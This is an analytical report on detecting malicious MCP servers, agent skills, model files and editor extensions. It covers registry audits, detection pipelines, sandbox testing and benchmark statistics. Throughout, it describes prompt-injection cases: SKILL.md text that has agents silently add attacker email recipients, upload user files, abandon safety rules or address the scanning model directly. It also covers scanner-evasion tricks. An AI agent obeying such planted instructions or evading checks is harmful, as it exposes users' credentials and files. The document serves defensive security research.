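The result is weak evidence of how well these catalogues could detect malicious code, because the code did nothing malicious and a good scanner might reasonably have passed it. The README is better evidence of how the catalogues check submissions. Anyone who read it, or had a language model read it, would have seen the admission, so it seems that nobody did. But the test covered only one server on three sites, and the sites may have changed since.

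Users didn't make up for the missing checks. Song and colleagues also built a mock catalogue of 13 servers, four of them malicious, and asked 20 people to choose servers for a travel-planning agent. Fifteen chose at least one malicious server. After the researchers told participants that four servers were malicious, only one person found all four, and eight found none. Most participants worked or studied in software or AI, so ordinary users would probably do worse.

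The situation in 2026 was only somewhat better. OX Security's *Anthropic design choice Exposes 150M+ Downloads and up to 200K Servers* reports a similar test in which nine of eleven registries accepted a malicious trial submission. OX Security's *The MCP Supply Chain Risk* adds that only GitHub's managed registry blocked it, which leaves one of the eleven unexplained. Some skill marketplaces run scanners, but these have gaps too. *A fake AI agent skill passed every security scanner* (Constantin, 2026) reports that AIR Security got a harmless fake skill past Cisco's and NVIDIA's scanners, and that the company says the skill reached 26,000 agents.

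In October 2026, OX published a study of 15,465 servers listed in five registries. OX describes the results in The Hacker News' *Welcome to the Jungle* (2026) and says that MCP marketplaces lack even an imperfect malware scanner like the one Google ran for Android apps in 2012. That claim is too sweeping, given OX's own finding about GitHub's registry, but it fits most of the others.

The 15,465 entries contained 5,095 distinct hostnames. About 2.3% of these no longer worked, and six were on expired domains that anyone could register for $4 to $12 a year. The buyer could take over an established server and receive requests from every agent that still has the old address in its configuration. Another 0.45%, or about 23 hostnames, used services that make a personal computer reachable from the public internet.

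OX also places 15.6% of the hostnames outside the United States, including 19 in China and 18 in Russia. Location matters to a company with rules about where its data may go, but it's weak evidence of malice, and an operator can move a server at any time. OX's figures don't include a count of malicious servers.

### Why the counts disagree

Published counts of MCP servers range from a few hundred to tens of thousands.

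| Source | Date | Where they looked | Count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guo, Hao and colleagues | July to September 2025 | Six registries | 16,950 distinct servers, 8,060 after filtering |
| Li and Gao | October 2025 | Six registries, including npm | 67,057 entries |
| Censys, as cited by Padilla | May 2026 | Internet-wide scan | Over 21,000 addresses |
| Padilla | July 2026 | Eleven sources, then a live test | 640 confirmed servers |
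| OX Security | October 2026 | Five registries | 15,465 entries, 5,095 hostnames |

Duplicates account for a lot of the difference. The six registries that Guo, Hao and colleagues crawled had 47,426 server entries but only 16,950 distinct servers. Many entries had a wrong GitHub address or none, so the researchers also compared descriptions, authors and licences to find duplicates. Padilla describes Li and Gao's 67,057 as registry entries, so that total may include many duplicates too. It also covers npm, which Guo, Hao and colleagues left out.

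Dead and empty entries matter about as much. Guo, Hao and colleagues discarded more than half of their 16,950 servers as placeholders, abandoned projects, or forks with nothing added. Only 26.4% of entries on the registry MCP Market passed their filter. The researchers checked 500 entries by hand and found that the filter had classified 93.5% of them correctly.

The other counts measure different things. Trend Micro's *Hunt Them All* covers about 19,000 servers whose source code the company collected from GitHub, whether or not anyone was running them. Padilla counted only servers that responded during one of his four scans, and he treats the total of 640 as a lower bound.

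Removing abandoned servers and unmodified forks can improve a census, but it can also make a search for malware miss threats. An abandoned server still runs if someone installs it, and an unmodified fork contains any payload the original had. Excluding unmodified forks could have removed most of the 487 repositories that AIR found. An analyst can examine identical copies only once but needs to record every address where a copy is available, because a user may find any of them.

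Counts of skills also vary widely. Guo, Jia and colleagues report 1.6 million skills on the marketplace SkillsMP and 64,000 on ClawHub. *Cybercriminals Plant Malicious AI Agents in Open Source Tools* (Palmer, 2026) reports that the security company ESET examined 900,000 skills from public repositories in the first half of 2026.

The choice of collection also affects the base rate, the share of its artifacts that are malicious. ESET blocked just over 3,000 skills as malicious, or about 0.3% of those it examined. Guo, Jia and colleagues cite a Snyk study that confirmed 76 malicious payloads among 3,984 skills on ClawHub, or about 2%. The two companies looked in different places and probably applied different standards, so neither figure is the base rate for skills in general. ESET's count had risen from about 600 at the start of its reporting period. More attacks, more skills and better detection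 may each explain part of the rise.

### What collection cannot see

A skill is a folder, so anyone can email it to a colleague or a victim. A skill shared this way appears in no catalogue, and an analyst will probably see it only if the recipient submits it somewhere. The same is true of artifacts in private repositories.

Companies also run private registries. When it launched the official registry, Model Context Protocol (2025) expected businesses with strict privacy and security requirements to build their own on top of the public data. Outsiders can't crawl these private registries. A company's copy of a public artifact may remain in one after the public registry has deleted the original, and only the company's staff can check.

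Internet scans can't find local servers, which Padilla thinks may make up most of the servers in use. Analysts can download many of them from package collections and GitHub, but these sources only show which servers are available, not which agents have connected to them.

An analyst cannot inspect the code a remote server runs, even when its operator has a public repository. OX points out that the running program can differ entirely from the published one. A hostile operator can also send harmless replies to anyone who looks like a scanner.

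Finally, a user or an agent can copy a server's code from GitHub and run it without installing a package, so services that monitor npm and PyPI will never detect it. Padilla looked for such projects by searching GitHub for MCP-related topics, file names, package names and descriptions. Attackers who want strangers to find a project have to use such terms, but those who send the link directly to a chosen victim can leave them out, and analysts may not learn of the project until the victim reports it.

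## Examining an artifact for malicious behaviour

Analysts who have collected tens of thousands of artifacts can't study each one closely. They run quick checks on the whole collection and slower ones on whatever the quick checks flag. The usual order is pattern rules, a language model that reads the instructions, a trial run in a monitored container, and human review.

Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do Not Mention This to the User*, put 98,380 skills through these steps and confirmed 157 as malicious. They collected the skills in January 2026 from two registries, skills.rest and SkillsMP, which mainly index skills stored on GitHub. The processing took about 72 hours on one server.

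| Step | What goes in | What comes out | Skills left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pattern rules and a language model | Every script and SKILL.md file | Passages that match a known technique | 4,287 |
| Trial run | The flagged skill, decoy credentials and a few tasks | A log of connections, commands and file changes | 762 |
| Human review | The log, the code and the skill's description | A judgement, with a confidence rating | 157 |

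### Pattern rules

A pattern rule is a search expression for text that often appears in malicious artifacts. Liu and colleagues wrote rules for 14 techniques, based on reported attacks and a trial on 200 randomly chosen skills. One rule finds code that reads environment variables with names like "key", "token" or "password", which often hold credentials. Other rules find web requests to outside addresses, or commands that download a script and run it immediately. The output is a list of matching lines, each labelled with a technique.

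Rules are fast, and anyone can check which line set one off, but they don't show why a program does something. Almost any skill that uses a paid online service, for example, reads a key from the environment and sends it to an outside address. Some rules are also crude. Liu and colleagues found that Cisco's Skill Scanner warned of code injection when a Python program called re.compile, a harmless function that prepares a text search, because the rule matched any function named "compile".

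Detection rules are harder to write for prose than for code. Liu and colleagues publish a simplified version of one prose rule, which matches "always", "never" or "must" followed by a word such as "run". This version would flag a harmless instruction to always run the tests. Their full rules must be narrower, because only 4.4% of the skills matched any of them.

Rules also miss whatever their authors didn't think of. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *MALSKILLS* that an attacker can rewrite a known command or get the same effect through a library that no rule mentions.

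### A language model that reads the instructions

To detect malicious text, Liu and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 the contents of SKILL.md and asked whether it contained attempts to override the user's instructions, hidden instructions, or attempts to push the agent towards unsafe actions. The model answered yes or no to each question and gave its evidence.

An email skill from their collection shows why rules aren't enough. Its SKILL.md instructed the agent to add an attacker's address as a hidden recipient, without asking the user or mentioning it in the conversation. Every email tool has recipients, so a rule has no suspicious command to match. A model that interprets the meaning of the instruction can easily detect the problem.

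Another skill was a near copy of a legitimate PowerPoint skill, with three lines added to a 484-line file. The new lines were instructions to run a backup script, which uploaded the user's files to an outside server. A model that reads only SKILL.md would find a sensible instruction to make a backup. To detect the theft, it would also have to read the script or compare the file with the original.

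Attackers can also tailor their text to the scanner, for example by giving a plausible reason for each suspicious step or addressing the scanning model directly.

The rules and the model together flagged 4,287 skills. Liu and colleagues classed the other 94,093 as likely benign and took them no further.

### Trial runs with decoy credentials

Liu and colleagues ran each flagged skill in a disposable, isolated Docker container. They put fake API and SSH keys in the container and recorded network traffic, system calls and file changes. They started each skill in the ways its documentation described and gave it inputs written by GPT-5.2, some typical and some deliberately awkward. They ran each skill three to five times, with a 60-second time limit.

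A skill went on to human review if it did any of the following:

- sent a decoy credential to an outside address
- contacted an address missing from its documentation, or sent unexpected data
- decoded hidden code that turned out to have an undocumented function
- tried to gain administrator rights without an apparent reason

Of the 4,287 skills, 762 did at least one of these things. Sending out a decoy credential is the strongest of the four signs of malice, because the credential has no legitimate use and so a benign program is unlikely to transmit it.

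A trial run misses any behaviour that doesn't occur during the run. Kaspersky's demonstration server, devtools-assistant, didn't search for keys until the model called one of its tools, so it would pass a test that only started it. The postmark-mcp package would pass unless the tester sent an email. Other malware waits for a certain date, or stays idle if it detects signs of a test environment.

Hostile instructions are even harder to test because the outcome depends on the agent. If the agent refuses, the log may look the same as for a harmless skill. When Guo, Jia and colleagues verified the malicious skills in their test collection, they therefore counted an instruction as confirmed hostile if the agent either obeyed it or recognised and refused it.

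The choice of agent therefore affects the result. *Benchmarking Security Risk Detection and Verification in Open Agentic Skill Ecosystems* (2026) describes a test in which a skill counts as malicious only if the log contains a concrete trace of harm. That standard is sensible, but the agent in the test ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023. A model this weak may fail to complete an attack that needs several steps, and may also follow an instruction that a current model would refuse.

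*SkillSentry*, a testing system from August 2026, addresses two other problems: decoys that the skill never encounters, and agents that misbehave on their own. It infers what a skill should be able to do from the skill's description, then builds matching services and files, along with credentials and private files that the skill has no right to use. It runs every task twice from the same starting state, once with the skill and once without. According to *SkillSentry* (2026), the system reports a harmful effect only if it was completed, was absent from the run without the skill, and went beyond what the skill had declared.

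*From Instructions to Exploits* (2026) proposes using each trial run to test one suspicion. Static analysis, which examines files without running them, first identifies a suspicious path, such as one that sends a credential in a web request. The trial run then checks whether the skill takes that path. Fixed rules decide the result from the logged events, so text in the skill can't persuade a model to give a favourable verdict at this stage. A run that never reaches the suspicious operation doesn't count as evidence of safety.

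The sandbox in *The Devil Wears Markdown* (2026) blocks dangerous actions and records the attempts, so an analyst can get evidence of a theft without letting it succeed. This makes testing safer, but it could also hide later stages of an attack, because the analyst can't observe what a payload would do if the sandbox blocks its download.

### Human review

Two of Liu's co-authors independently reviewed all 762 skills. They read the log, inspected the flagged code and compared the skill's documentation with its behaviour. Each then judged the skill malicious or benign and rated their confidence as uncertain, probable or definite. A skill counted as malicious only if both reviewers considered it at least probably malicious and it showed signs of deliberate abuse, not just a bug.

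The reviewers rejected 605 skills. Most were legitimate tools with sensitive functions, such as credential managers and programs for testing a network's defences. A password manager and a password stealer may leave similar traces in a log, but a person who knows what the tool is for can often tell them apart.

Liu and colleagues report that the two reviewers agreed on 94.5% of skills. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement and equals 1 when agreement is perfect, was 0.89. However, they report only nine disagreements, while 94.5% agreement on 762 skills would leave about 42. The agreement rate and kappa are consistent with a set in which half the skills are malicious, where chance agreement is 50% and kappa is (0.945 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.89, so the researchers may have measured agreement on a smaller, balanced set. The reviewers seem to have agreed well in any case, but they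 had also written the pattern rules, and outsiders might have disagreed with them more often.

They then labelled 632 separate problems in the 157 malicious skills. Of these, 84.2% were in SKILL.md and only 8.5% in executable code. Liu and colleagues conclude that detection has to start with natural language, but the figures only partly support this. Only 209 of the 632 problems belong to the four categories they call instruction-level attacks, so at least 323 of the 532 problems in SKILL.md must be of other kinds, such as commands to download and run a script. Pattern rules can find such commands as easily in a text file as in a program, as long as someone applies them to the text file. The 84.2% figure also depends heavily on one publisher, whose templated skills make up 54.1% of the 157.

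After Liu and colleagues reported the 157 skills, the registries removed all of them, including ten that were still listed when the researchers submitted their paper. The researchers treat this as independent confirmation, but it is fairly weak, because a registry that receives a detailed malware report has little reason to keep the skill, even if it hasn't checked for itself. Removing a skill from an index also doesn't delete the original. Wang and colleagues still retrieved 57 of the 157 from GitHub for their study.

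Liu and colleagues also measured their pipeline's precision at 99.6%. The malicious half of that test came from the same 157 skills, which the pipeline had already caught, so the result is weak evidence of how it would perform on new skills.

### What the count of 157 leaves out

Two researchers reviewed 413 of the 4,130 candidates that the pipeline had flagged but not confirmed, to estimate how many attacks it had missed. Eight (1.9%) were attacks that the trial run had missed because a payload stored in one session would run only in a later one. Twenty (4.9%) were legitimate security tools. The other 385 (93.2%) contained triggers that did not fire during the 60-second trial run.

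In their appendix, Liu and colleagues call the 93.2% "dormant malware". Taken literally, this would mean that there were about 3,850 more malicious skills and that the pipeline missed 96% of all malicious skills. It would also mean that the first step, which used pattern rules and a language model, was right about 95% of the time. That contradicts their own argument that static analysis can't reliably separate malicious behaviour from ordinary functions. It also conflicts with the human review. The reviewers judged most of the 605 rejected skills, more than 300, to be legitimate tools, while the sample implies only about 200 legitimate tools in all 4,130.

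It is more likely that many of these triggers are ordinary program conditions, such as a check that runs code only on a certain kind of machine, and that the researchers didn't establish what each would do. The right verdict on such skills is "suspicious". Some are probably malicious, but the study doesn't show how many.

The 1.9% is easier to use. Scaled up, it adds about 78 skills and brings the total to around 235. The figure of 78 is based on only eight cases, so the true number of such attacks could plausibly be anywhere from 35 to 155.

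None of this covers the 94,093 skills that matched no pattern. The researchers looked at a few of those to find 150 harmless examples for a test, and replaced 12 because the two reviewers disagreed about them, but don't explain the disagreements. If even one of the 12 was malicious, that would suggest nearly 600 malicious skills among the unflagged ones, though an estimate from one case is very unreliable.

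The 157 skills are therefore those that did something visibly wrong within a minute in a Linux container and that two reviewers agreed were malicious. They probably make a very good blocklist, but 157 is only a minimum for the number of malicious skills the registries held.

The result was also hard to repeat. When Wang and colleagues ran the published pipeline on the 57 skills they had retrieved, it detected only six. They don't say why, but the attackers' servers may have gone offline, the repositories may have changed, or the published software may differ from the version that produced the original result. An analyst should keep the log and a copy of anything the artifact downloaded so that others can check the verdict, since a later run may not reproduce them.

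### Connecting evidence across files

Wang and colleagues designed their detector, MalSkills, for payloads that no single file reveals. In their example, a skill is presented as a way to diagnose connection problems, and each of its files looks fairly ordinary by itself. The instructions in SKILL.md have the agent prepare a bundle of diagnostic information. A configuration file copies the user's Amazon cloud credentials into the bundle and specifies an upload address. A script then sends the bundle there.

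MalSkills works in three stages:

1. It lists the sensitive operations in every file, such as reading a credential, running a command or contacting a server. A set of 2,665 rules finds the explicit ones. A language model looks for those that the rules miss, under instructions to extract facts and not to give a verdict.
2. It builds a graph that connects each operation to the data it uses, and traces how the data moves between files. In the example, the graph links the credential file to the bundle and the bundle to the upload.
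3. It checks the graph for known malicious patterns and gives a summary to a language model, which judges whether the connected operations amount to an attack.

When the model repeatedly finds the same operation in different skills, MalSkills adds a rule to detect it, so later scans don't need the model for that operation.

Wang and colleagues tested which parts of the system matter, using 100 malicious and 100 popular harmless skills. The full system caught 92 of the malicious skills and raised five false alarms. Without the model's final judgement, false alarms rose to 49. Without the rules in the first stage, the system caught only 27 malicious skills. So on this set the system relied mainly on the rules to find malicious skills and on the model to rule out false alarms. With the model removed from the first stage, the system caught only one fewer, perhaps because others had already discovered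 the attacks in the set, and such attacks tend to be more obvious.

The researchers then scanned 150,108 skills from seven registries. MalSkills flagged 620, and human reviewers confirmed 400 as malicious. Most of these stole data. Of the 400, 262 came from the three registries that already ran some kind of security check.

Wang and colleagues' count of 400 and Liu's count of 157 measure different things. Wang and colleagues didn't run the skills, so "confirmed" means that two reviewers, with a third to settle disagreements, found the evidence in the files convincing. Their count therefore includes skills whose payload would never have run in a short test, but also some whose payload might not work at all. When they wrote, the registries had not yet responded to their reports.

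Many of the 220 rejected flags were for benign skills that download and run an installer or log in to a remote service. To judge an installer, an analyst often has to examine what it downloads, which isn't in the skill. MalSkills tends to miss attacks that contain no clearly sensitive operation, such as documentation that leads the user to download something.

### Reading only the passages that draw attention

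Having a strong language model read every skill in full costs money and may also work less well, because the model can miss a short payload in pages of harmless documentation. *Detecting Malicious Agent Skills in the Wild using Attention* (Etteib, Lunghi and Bissyandé, 2026) describes a method called Locate-and-Judge, in which a small model picks out a few passages for a larger model to judge.

It relies on attention, the mechanism by which a language model weighs the earlier parts of a text as it processes each new part. The researchers reason that a hostile instruction can work only if it draws the model's attention. Their program splits a skill into passages such as paragraphs, list items and blocks of code. A small model then reads the whole skill, with a request to understand how the agent should behave. The program averages the attention each word or word fragment receives over the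 model's last four layers, then adds up these averages within each passage. The five passages with the highest totals go to the larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which estimates how likely each is to contain a malicious instruction. If any estimate exceeds a set threshold, the program flags the skill.

The laboratory evidence for the attention step is mixed. In a test with 21 malicious skills, the five passages ranked highest by attention included the hostile one in 86% of cases, but counting suspicious keywords did equally well. With ten passages, attention included it in 95% of cases and keyword counting in 86%. The larger model, which judges the passages, limited detection more. With five passages, the complete method caught 11 of the 21 skills, so the larger model failed to flag several hostile instructions it was given.

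Etteib and colleagues used Locate-and-Judge to scan 134,934 skills from three marketplaces for about $34. Having the same judge read every skill in full cost about $76. That saving is too small to matter to a registry, so the better argument for Locate-and-Judge is that it found more malicious skills. The two approaches turned up 131 skills that the reviewers agreed were malicious, of which Locate-and-Judge flagged 109 and the full reading 81. The gap was wider among the 82 that posed as useful tools, where Locate-and-Judge flagged 68 and the full reading 37. One of these tools offered to prepare a software project for release and uploaded every password and key file it found there. These figures overstate the share of malicious skills that either approach catches, because the 131 don't include any that both missed.

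The researchers give a precision of 83%, which is harder to interpret than it looks. They reviewed 359 flagged skills:

| Reviewers' judgement | Skills |
|---|---|
| Malicious | 131 |
| Offensive security tools, not aimed at the user | 80 |
| False alarms | 27 |
| Still disputed after review | 121 |

The 83% is 131 / (131 + 27), which excludes security tools and disputed cases. Reviewers agreed that 36% of all the flags reviewed were malicious. This lower figure is also relevant to anyone planning to block skills automatically, because blocking would affect the disputed skills too.

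A third of the cases in Etteib and colleagues' study stayed in dispute, compared with a handful in Liu's. Etteib and colleagues worked from text alone and never ran a skill, while Liu's reviewers had logs of what each skill had done and settled their few disagreements with extra evidence, such as a recording of a credential leaving the container. Etteib's reviewers also had to choose among four categories, which leaves more room to disagree, but the contrast still suggests that a trial run is worthwhile for borderline cases.

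Locate-and-Judge isn't designed to examine separate scripts, and it can miss short installation commands. Of the 22 malicious skills that only the full reading caught, 13 hid a one-line installer that the program hadn't separated from the surrounding text. The researchers suggest adding a full reading as a second check, and the prices give little reason not to.

### Snyk's 76 confirmed payloads

The 76 malicious payloads that the security company Snyk confirmed on ClawHub come from a scan in early February 2026. Snyk's scanner combines fixed rules with several language models and sorts problems by severity. Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (*Technical Report*, 2026) found at least one critical problem in 534 of the 3,984 skills scanned. They confirmed the 76 payloads by hand but hadn't had time to review every flagged skill, so 76 is a minimum. Eight were still available on ClawHub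 when they published.

According to the report, two of those eight took "no malicious action per se". They inserted strange characters into the agent's messages and tried to persuade the agent to abandon its safety rules. Snyk counts them as malicious, though another reviewer might call them vandalism or an experiment.

Beurer-Kellner and colleagues report that their critical-level detectors caught 90 to 100% of the confirmed malicious skills. But the confirmed set included only skills that the scanner had flagged, so the detectors were bound to do well. It is better evidence that they raised no false alarms on the 100 most popular skills on the registry skills.sh, though those skills are probably cleaner and better written than most, and so less likely to set off an alarm.

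The study's count based on human review is 76, but others have repeated larger numbers. The headline of Snyk's blog post (2026) announced 1,467 malicious payloads, but in the body 1,467 is the number of skills with any security flaw, including careless handling of a password. Wang and colleagues cite the study as documenting 1,467 malicious payloads. The Next Web's *The AI industry's model and agent skill repositories are full of malware* (2026) credits Snyk with finding about 900 malicious skills, which disagrees with Snyk's own count.

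### Model files

A pickle file can carry instructions that run when a program loads it, so the best first step is usually to list those instructions, which an analyst can do without loading the file. A model has little need to start other programs or open network connections, so instructions that do so stand out more than they would in a skill. They aren't proof of malice, since some legitimate models run custom code when they load.

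Hugging Face checks uploads with a tool called Picklescan, which looks for functions listed as dangerous. In January 2025, researchers at ReversingLabs found two models on the site that contained malicious code but carried no warning. Each file had a reverse shell near its start. This is a program that connects to the attacker's machine and lets the attacker issue commands.

The two models were in the format of PyTorch, a common machine-learning library that normally packs its files as ZIP archives. These used 7z archives instead, which ReversingLabs thinks Picklescan probably couldn't open. PyTorch's standard loading function couldn't open them either, so an ordinary user would have had trouble running the payload. ReversingLabs thinks the models look more like a trial of the method than a finished attack.

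Both files were also damaged after the malicious part. ReversingLabs showed with its own test files that Picklescan reported an error on a damaged file but didn't warn of the dangerous function inside. The program that loads a pickle file executes each instruction as it reads it, so the payload runs before the program reaches the damage and stops. Hugging Face removed the two models within 24 hours and changed Picklescan to detect threats in damaged files. A scanner that can't open or fully read a file should report that it hasn't examined it, because users can easily mistake the absence of a warning for a clean result.

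Counts of flagged models need the same caution as counts of flagged skills. The Next Web reports that the security company Protect AI, which scans models for Hugging Face, found about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious" issues in 51,700 models, out of more than four million. The flagged models are a little over 1% of the total, and a scan can flag a model just for using an unsafe format or function.

Malicious code may also sit outside the model file. HiddenLayer's *Malware Found in Trending Hugging Face Repository "Open-OSS/privacy-filter"* (2026) describes a repository that, in May 2026, imitated a model OpenAI had released. Its description copied OpenAI's almost word for word but told users to run a script. The script displayed fake training output, fetched a command from a public text-sharing site and, on Windows, used it to install an infostealer. The repository reached the top of Hugging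 Face's trending list, with about 244,000 downloads in under 18 hours, though HiddenLayer believes the attackers inflated the numbers.

Scanning the weights would have found nothing wrong, and the safer safetensors format wouldn't have protected anyone who ran the script. An analyst has to treat such a repository like a skill and examine its instructions and scripts as well as the model.

The case also shows that test results depend on the machine used. On Linux the script would fetch the command and then fail silently, so a container like Liu's would record one odd web request and no theft. On Windows the infostealer checked for signs of a virtual machine or an analyst's tools, but HiddenLayer still got it to run in a sandbox and recorded the address it sent the stolen data to.

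### Extensions

Code editor extensions are hard to examine because many have legitimate reasons to behave like data-stealing malware. An AI coding assistant reads the user's files and sends parts of them to a remote server, where a model writes the answer. A rule that flags any program that reads files and then contacts a server would flag nearly all such assistants.

In January 2026, Koi exposed two AI assistants for the editor Visual Studio Code that took advantage of this. They answered coding questions as promised, but also captured every file the user opened and every edit, and sent them to servers in China without telling the user. The Hacker News (2026) reports 1,340,869 installs for "ChatGPT - 中文版" and 151,751 for ChatMoss. Both were still available in Microsoft's official marketplace when the reports appeared. The number of people affected is probably lower than the total of 1.5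 million installs, because one person can install an extension on several machines or install both.

Starting these extensions in a container would show very little unless someone, or a script that imitates a user, opens and changes files in the editor. A useful test is to open a decoy file containing a unique phrase, ask the assistant nothing, and watch whether the phrase leaves the machine. If it does, the analyst can check whether the documentation gives a reason. Some legitimate assistants upload a whole project in advance so that they can answer faster, but their developers should disclose this and let the user turn it off.

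Both extensions contained the same spyware, under different publishers' names. An analyst who had worked out what one did could have recognised the other by comparing the code, without running it.

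## How much a scanner's verdict establishes

A scanner can miss a malicious artifact or flag a harmless one. Recall is the share of malicious artifacts that it flags, and the false positive rate is the share of harmless ones that it flags. Researchers can measure both on a collection of artifacts they already know to be malicious or harmless. A user who sees a warning needs to know the scanner's precision, which is the share of flagged artifacts that are malicious. Precision also depends on the base rate, the share of all scanned artifacts that are malicious, which researchers choose when they build a test set.

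### A test set of working attacks

MalSkillBench, which Guo, Jia and colleagues released in June 2026, contains 3,944 malicious skills and 4,000 presumed harmless ones. Only 703 of the malicious skills are real, collected from earlier disclosures, and another 27 come from the test suites of existing scanners. The researchers generated the other 3,214 because the real skills were so alike that they could test a detector on only a few campaigns.

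The benchmark divides possible attacks into 108 types, according to where the payload sits (in code, in instructions or split between the two), what it does and how it is hidden. For each type, a language model with its refusals removed took a popular harmless skill and added a payload modelled on known malware or known hostile prompts. A coding agent then ran the result in a monitored container. The skill entered the benchmark only if the system log showed the expected behaviour, or if a second model gave at least 70% confidence that the attack had worked or that the agent had noticed and refused it. If the skill failed this check, the first model got an explanation and up to three more tries.

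Of 3,757 candidates, 85.6% passed. The pass rate was 94.5% for hostile code and 75.8% for hostile instructions. It fell to 62.5% for instructions hidden in comments or invisible characters, so this kind of concealment has a drawback for attackers too. Hostile instructions often leave no trace in a system log, so their labels rest mostly on the second model's classification. Two reviewers checked 300 generated skills and agreed with every label.

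The harmless half consists of ClawHub's most downloaded skills, all of which had passed the registry's own screening. *MaliciousSkillBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) is a later benchmark that merges 13 public collections. It doesn't count a skill as harmless just because a scanner passed it, and it leaves these 4,000 skills out of its main test set. A few of them may be malicious, though probably too few to change the results much. Wang, Liu and colleagues also found that the 3,944 malicious skills contain only 3,430 different texts.

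### Hostile instructions are harder to detect

Guo, Jia and colleagues tested twelve configurations of scanners that can check skills. The three strongest all use a language model:

| Detector | Recall, all malicious skills | Recall, hostile code | Recall, hostile instructions | Harmless skills flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner, full mode | 98.4% | 99.8% | 97.6% | 937 (23.4%) |
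| Cisco Skill Scanner, with a language model | 92.7% | 96.5% | 83.1% | 1,465 (36.6%) |
| AI-Infra-Guard, from Tencent | 86.6% | 99.2% | 74.8% | 620 (15.5%) |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, rules only | 35.6% | 46.9% | 18.7% | 384 (9.6%) |

(The numbers of missed skills add up only if the two middle columns cover the generated skills and leave out the real ones.)

Guo, Jia and colleagues found that Sentry, the strongest detector, caught 98.4% of all the malicious skills and 97.6% of the hostile instructions. The other detectors' recall dropped sharply on hostile instructions. These results contradict what they write in their abstract, that the strongest detector reached 98.4% recall on injected code and collapsed on hostile instructions.

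Hostile code usually contains something concrete, such as a command that downloads a file. Hostile instructions may look just like those in a harmless skill, which also tell the agent what role to play, what to aim for and how to answer. The detector therefore has to judge whether an instruction serves the skill's advertised task. AI-Infra-Guard and Cisco's scanner did worst at detecting skills that slip biased or false content into the agent's answers, catching 35.8% and 32.1% of them. Sentry's scanner did much better, but it also flagged almost a quarter of the most popular skills on ClawHub.

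Some of Sentry's lead may come from the model it used. The researchers ran Sentry with Claude Haiku 4.5 and the other two scanners with GPT-5.4 mini, so the test compares combinations of scanner and model. Both models are small, and a stronger one might improve any of the three scanners.

### Why VirusTotal's recall moved by 66 points

VirusTotal was one of the weakest tools on the full set of malicious skills in MalSkillBench, catching 21.6% of them, but one of the best on the 703 real ones, catching 87.9%.

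This is because 609 of the 703 real skills deliver malware, mostly by having the user or the agent install a fake prerequisite. Antivirus engines are good at recognising such files, and VirusTotal caught 99.3% of these 609 skills. It caught only 3 of the 33 that steal credentials and 3 of the 18 that send out other data. On the rest of the benchmark, its recall works out at about 7%.

Neither 21.6% nor 87.9% is the recall a user can expect. The real skills came from public disclosures, so antivirus companies had probably had time to learn about them, while someone installing a new skill needs a scanner that works on the first day. The real skills also reflect what only a few attackers were doing at the time. The generated skills were new to every engine and show what attackers could do, but they overrepresent exotic attacks. About 29% of them target the agent's own goals, identity or rules,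 compared with 12 of the 703 real ones (1.7%).

The same caution applies to VirusTotal's false positive rate. It flagged only 4 of the 4,000 harmless skills, or 0.1%. But ClawHub screens skills with VirusTotal, according to *Context Matters* (Holzbauer, Schmidt et al., 2026), so skills that VirusTotal flags were less likely to be in the set. *ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera et al., 2026) gives VirusTotal's results for almost the whole registry, where it flagged 4.4% of the skills judged clean in the registry's final review. Part of the gap may come from definitions, since *ClawHub Security Signals* counts a "suspicious" result as a flag.

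### Detectors built for other material

Guo, Jia and colleagues also tried eleven tools made for other purposes, five for software packages and six for protecting language models from hostile prompts. DataSentinel, one of the second group, caught 99.7% of the malicious skills but also flagged 3,979 of the 4,000 harmless ones. Another, Attention Tracker, had a recall of 100% because it flagged every skill in the benchmark.

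These tools look for prompt injection, an attack in which instructions hidden in other material, such as a web page, take control of a model. Instructions in a web page are a fair reason for alarm, but a skill consists of instructions, so a detector that reacts to them will flag nearly every skill. Guo, Jia and colleagues also blame the length of skills and the amount of code in them. A flag from DataSentinel is almost no evidence that a skill is malicious, because harmless skills are about as likely to be flagged.

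Other tools in this group raised few false alarms but missed many malicious skills. GuardDog, a package scanner, flagged only 49 harmless skills but caught just 15.4% of the malicious ones.

Combining tools didn't solve the problem. If a flag from either of two tools is enough, their false alarms add up, and if both must agree, most attacks go undetected. The researchers also required Sentry's scanner or AI-Infra-Guard to agree with one package tool and one prompt tool. The best of these combinations cut the false positive rate to between 1.2% and 1.6%, but recall was about 36%.

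### From recall to precision

Let b be the base rate, r the recall and f the false positive rate. A share b × r of all artifacts is malicious and flagged, and a share (1 − b) × f is harmless and flagged. Precision is the first share divided by the sum of the two:

precision = (b × r) / (b × r + (1 − b) × f)

Suppose a scanner checks 100,000 skills, of which 0.16% are malicious, the share that Liu and colleagues confirmed as malicious in their collection. Suppose also that the scanner has 95% recall and a 2% false positive rate, a combination that no tool in MalSkillBench achieved.

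| | Malicious | Harmless | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 152 | 1,997 | 2,149 |
| Passed | 8 | 97,843 | 97,851 |
| Total | 160 | 99,840 | 100,000 |

Of the 2,149 skills the scanner flags, 152 are malicious, a precision of about 7%. About 13 in 14 warnings are false, even though the scanner flags only 2% of harmless skills, because there are 624 harmless skills for every malicious one. Among the skills that pass, about one in 12,000 is malicious, compared with one in 625 before the scan.

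On a test set with 50,000 malicious and 50,000 harmless skills, the same scanner raises 47,500 true alarms and 1,000 false ones, for a precision of 98%. Precision is higher than before because this set contains 312 times as many malicious skills. Precision from a balanced test therefore doesn't carry over to a registry. Recall and the false positive rate can carry over, but only if the skills in the registry resemble those in the test.

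Liu's study contains a real example. The pipeline's precision was 99.6% on a half-malicious test set, but on the actual registries the reviewers confirmed only 157 of the 762 skills that the automated steps had left, or 21%. (The comparison assumes that the 99.6% describes the automated steps alone, which the paper leaves unclear.)

The next table applies MalSkillBench's rates to a base rate of 0.16%. The results are rough because a detector's rates on ClawHub's most popular skills may not hold for obscure ones.

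| Detector | Precision in the benchmark | Precision at a 0.16% base rate | Malicious among passed skills |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentry Skill Scanner, full mode | 80.5% | 0.7% | 1 in 29,000 |
| AI-Infra-Guard | 84.6% | 0.9% | 1 in 3,900 |
| Cisco Skill Scanner, with a language model | 71.4% | 0.4% | 1 in 5,400 |
| Snyk Agent Scan | 93.2% | 2.2% | 1 in 860 |
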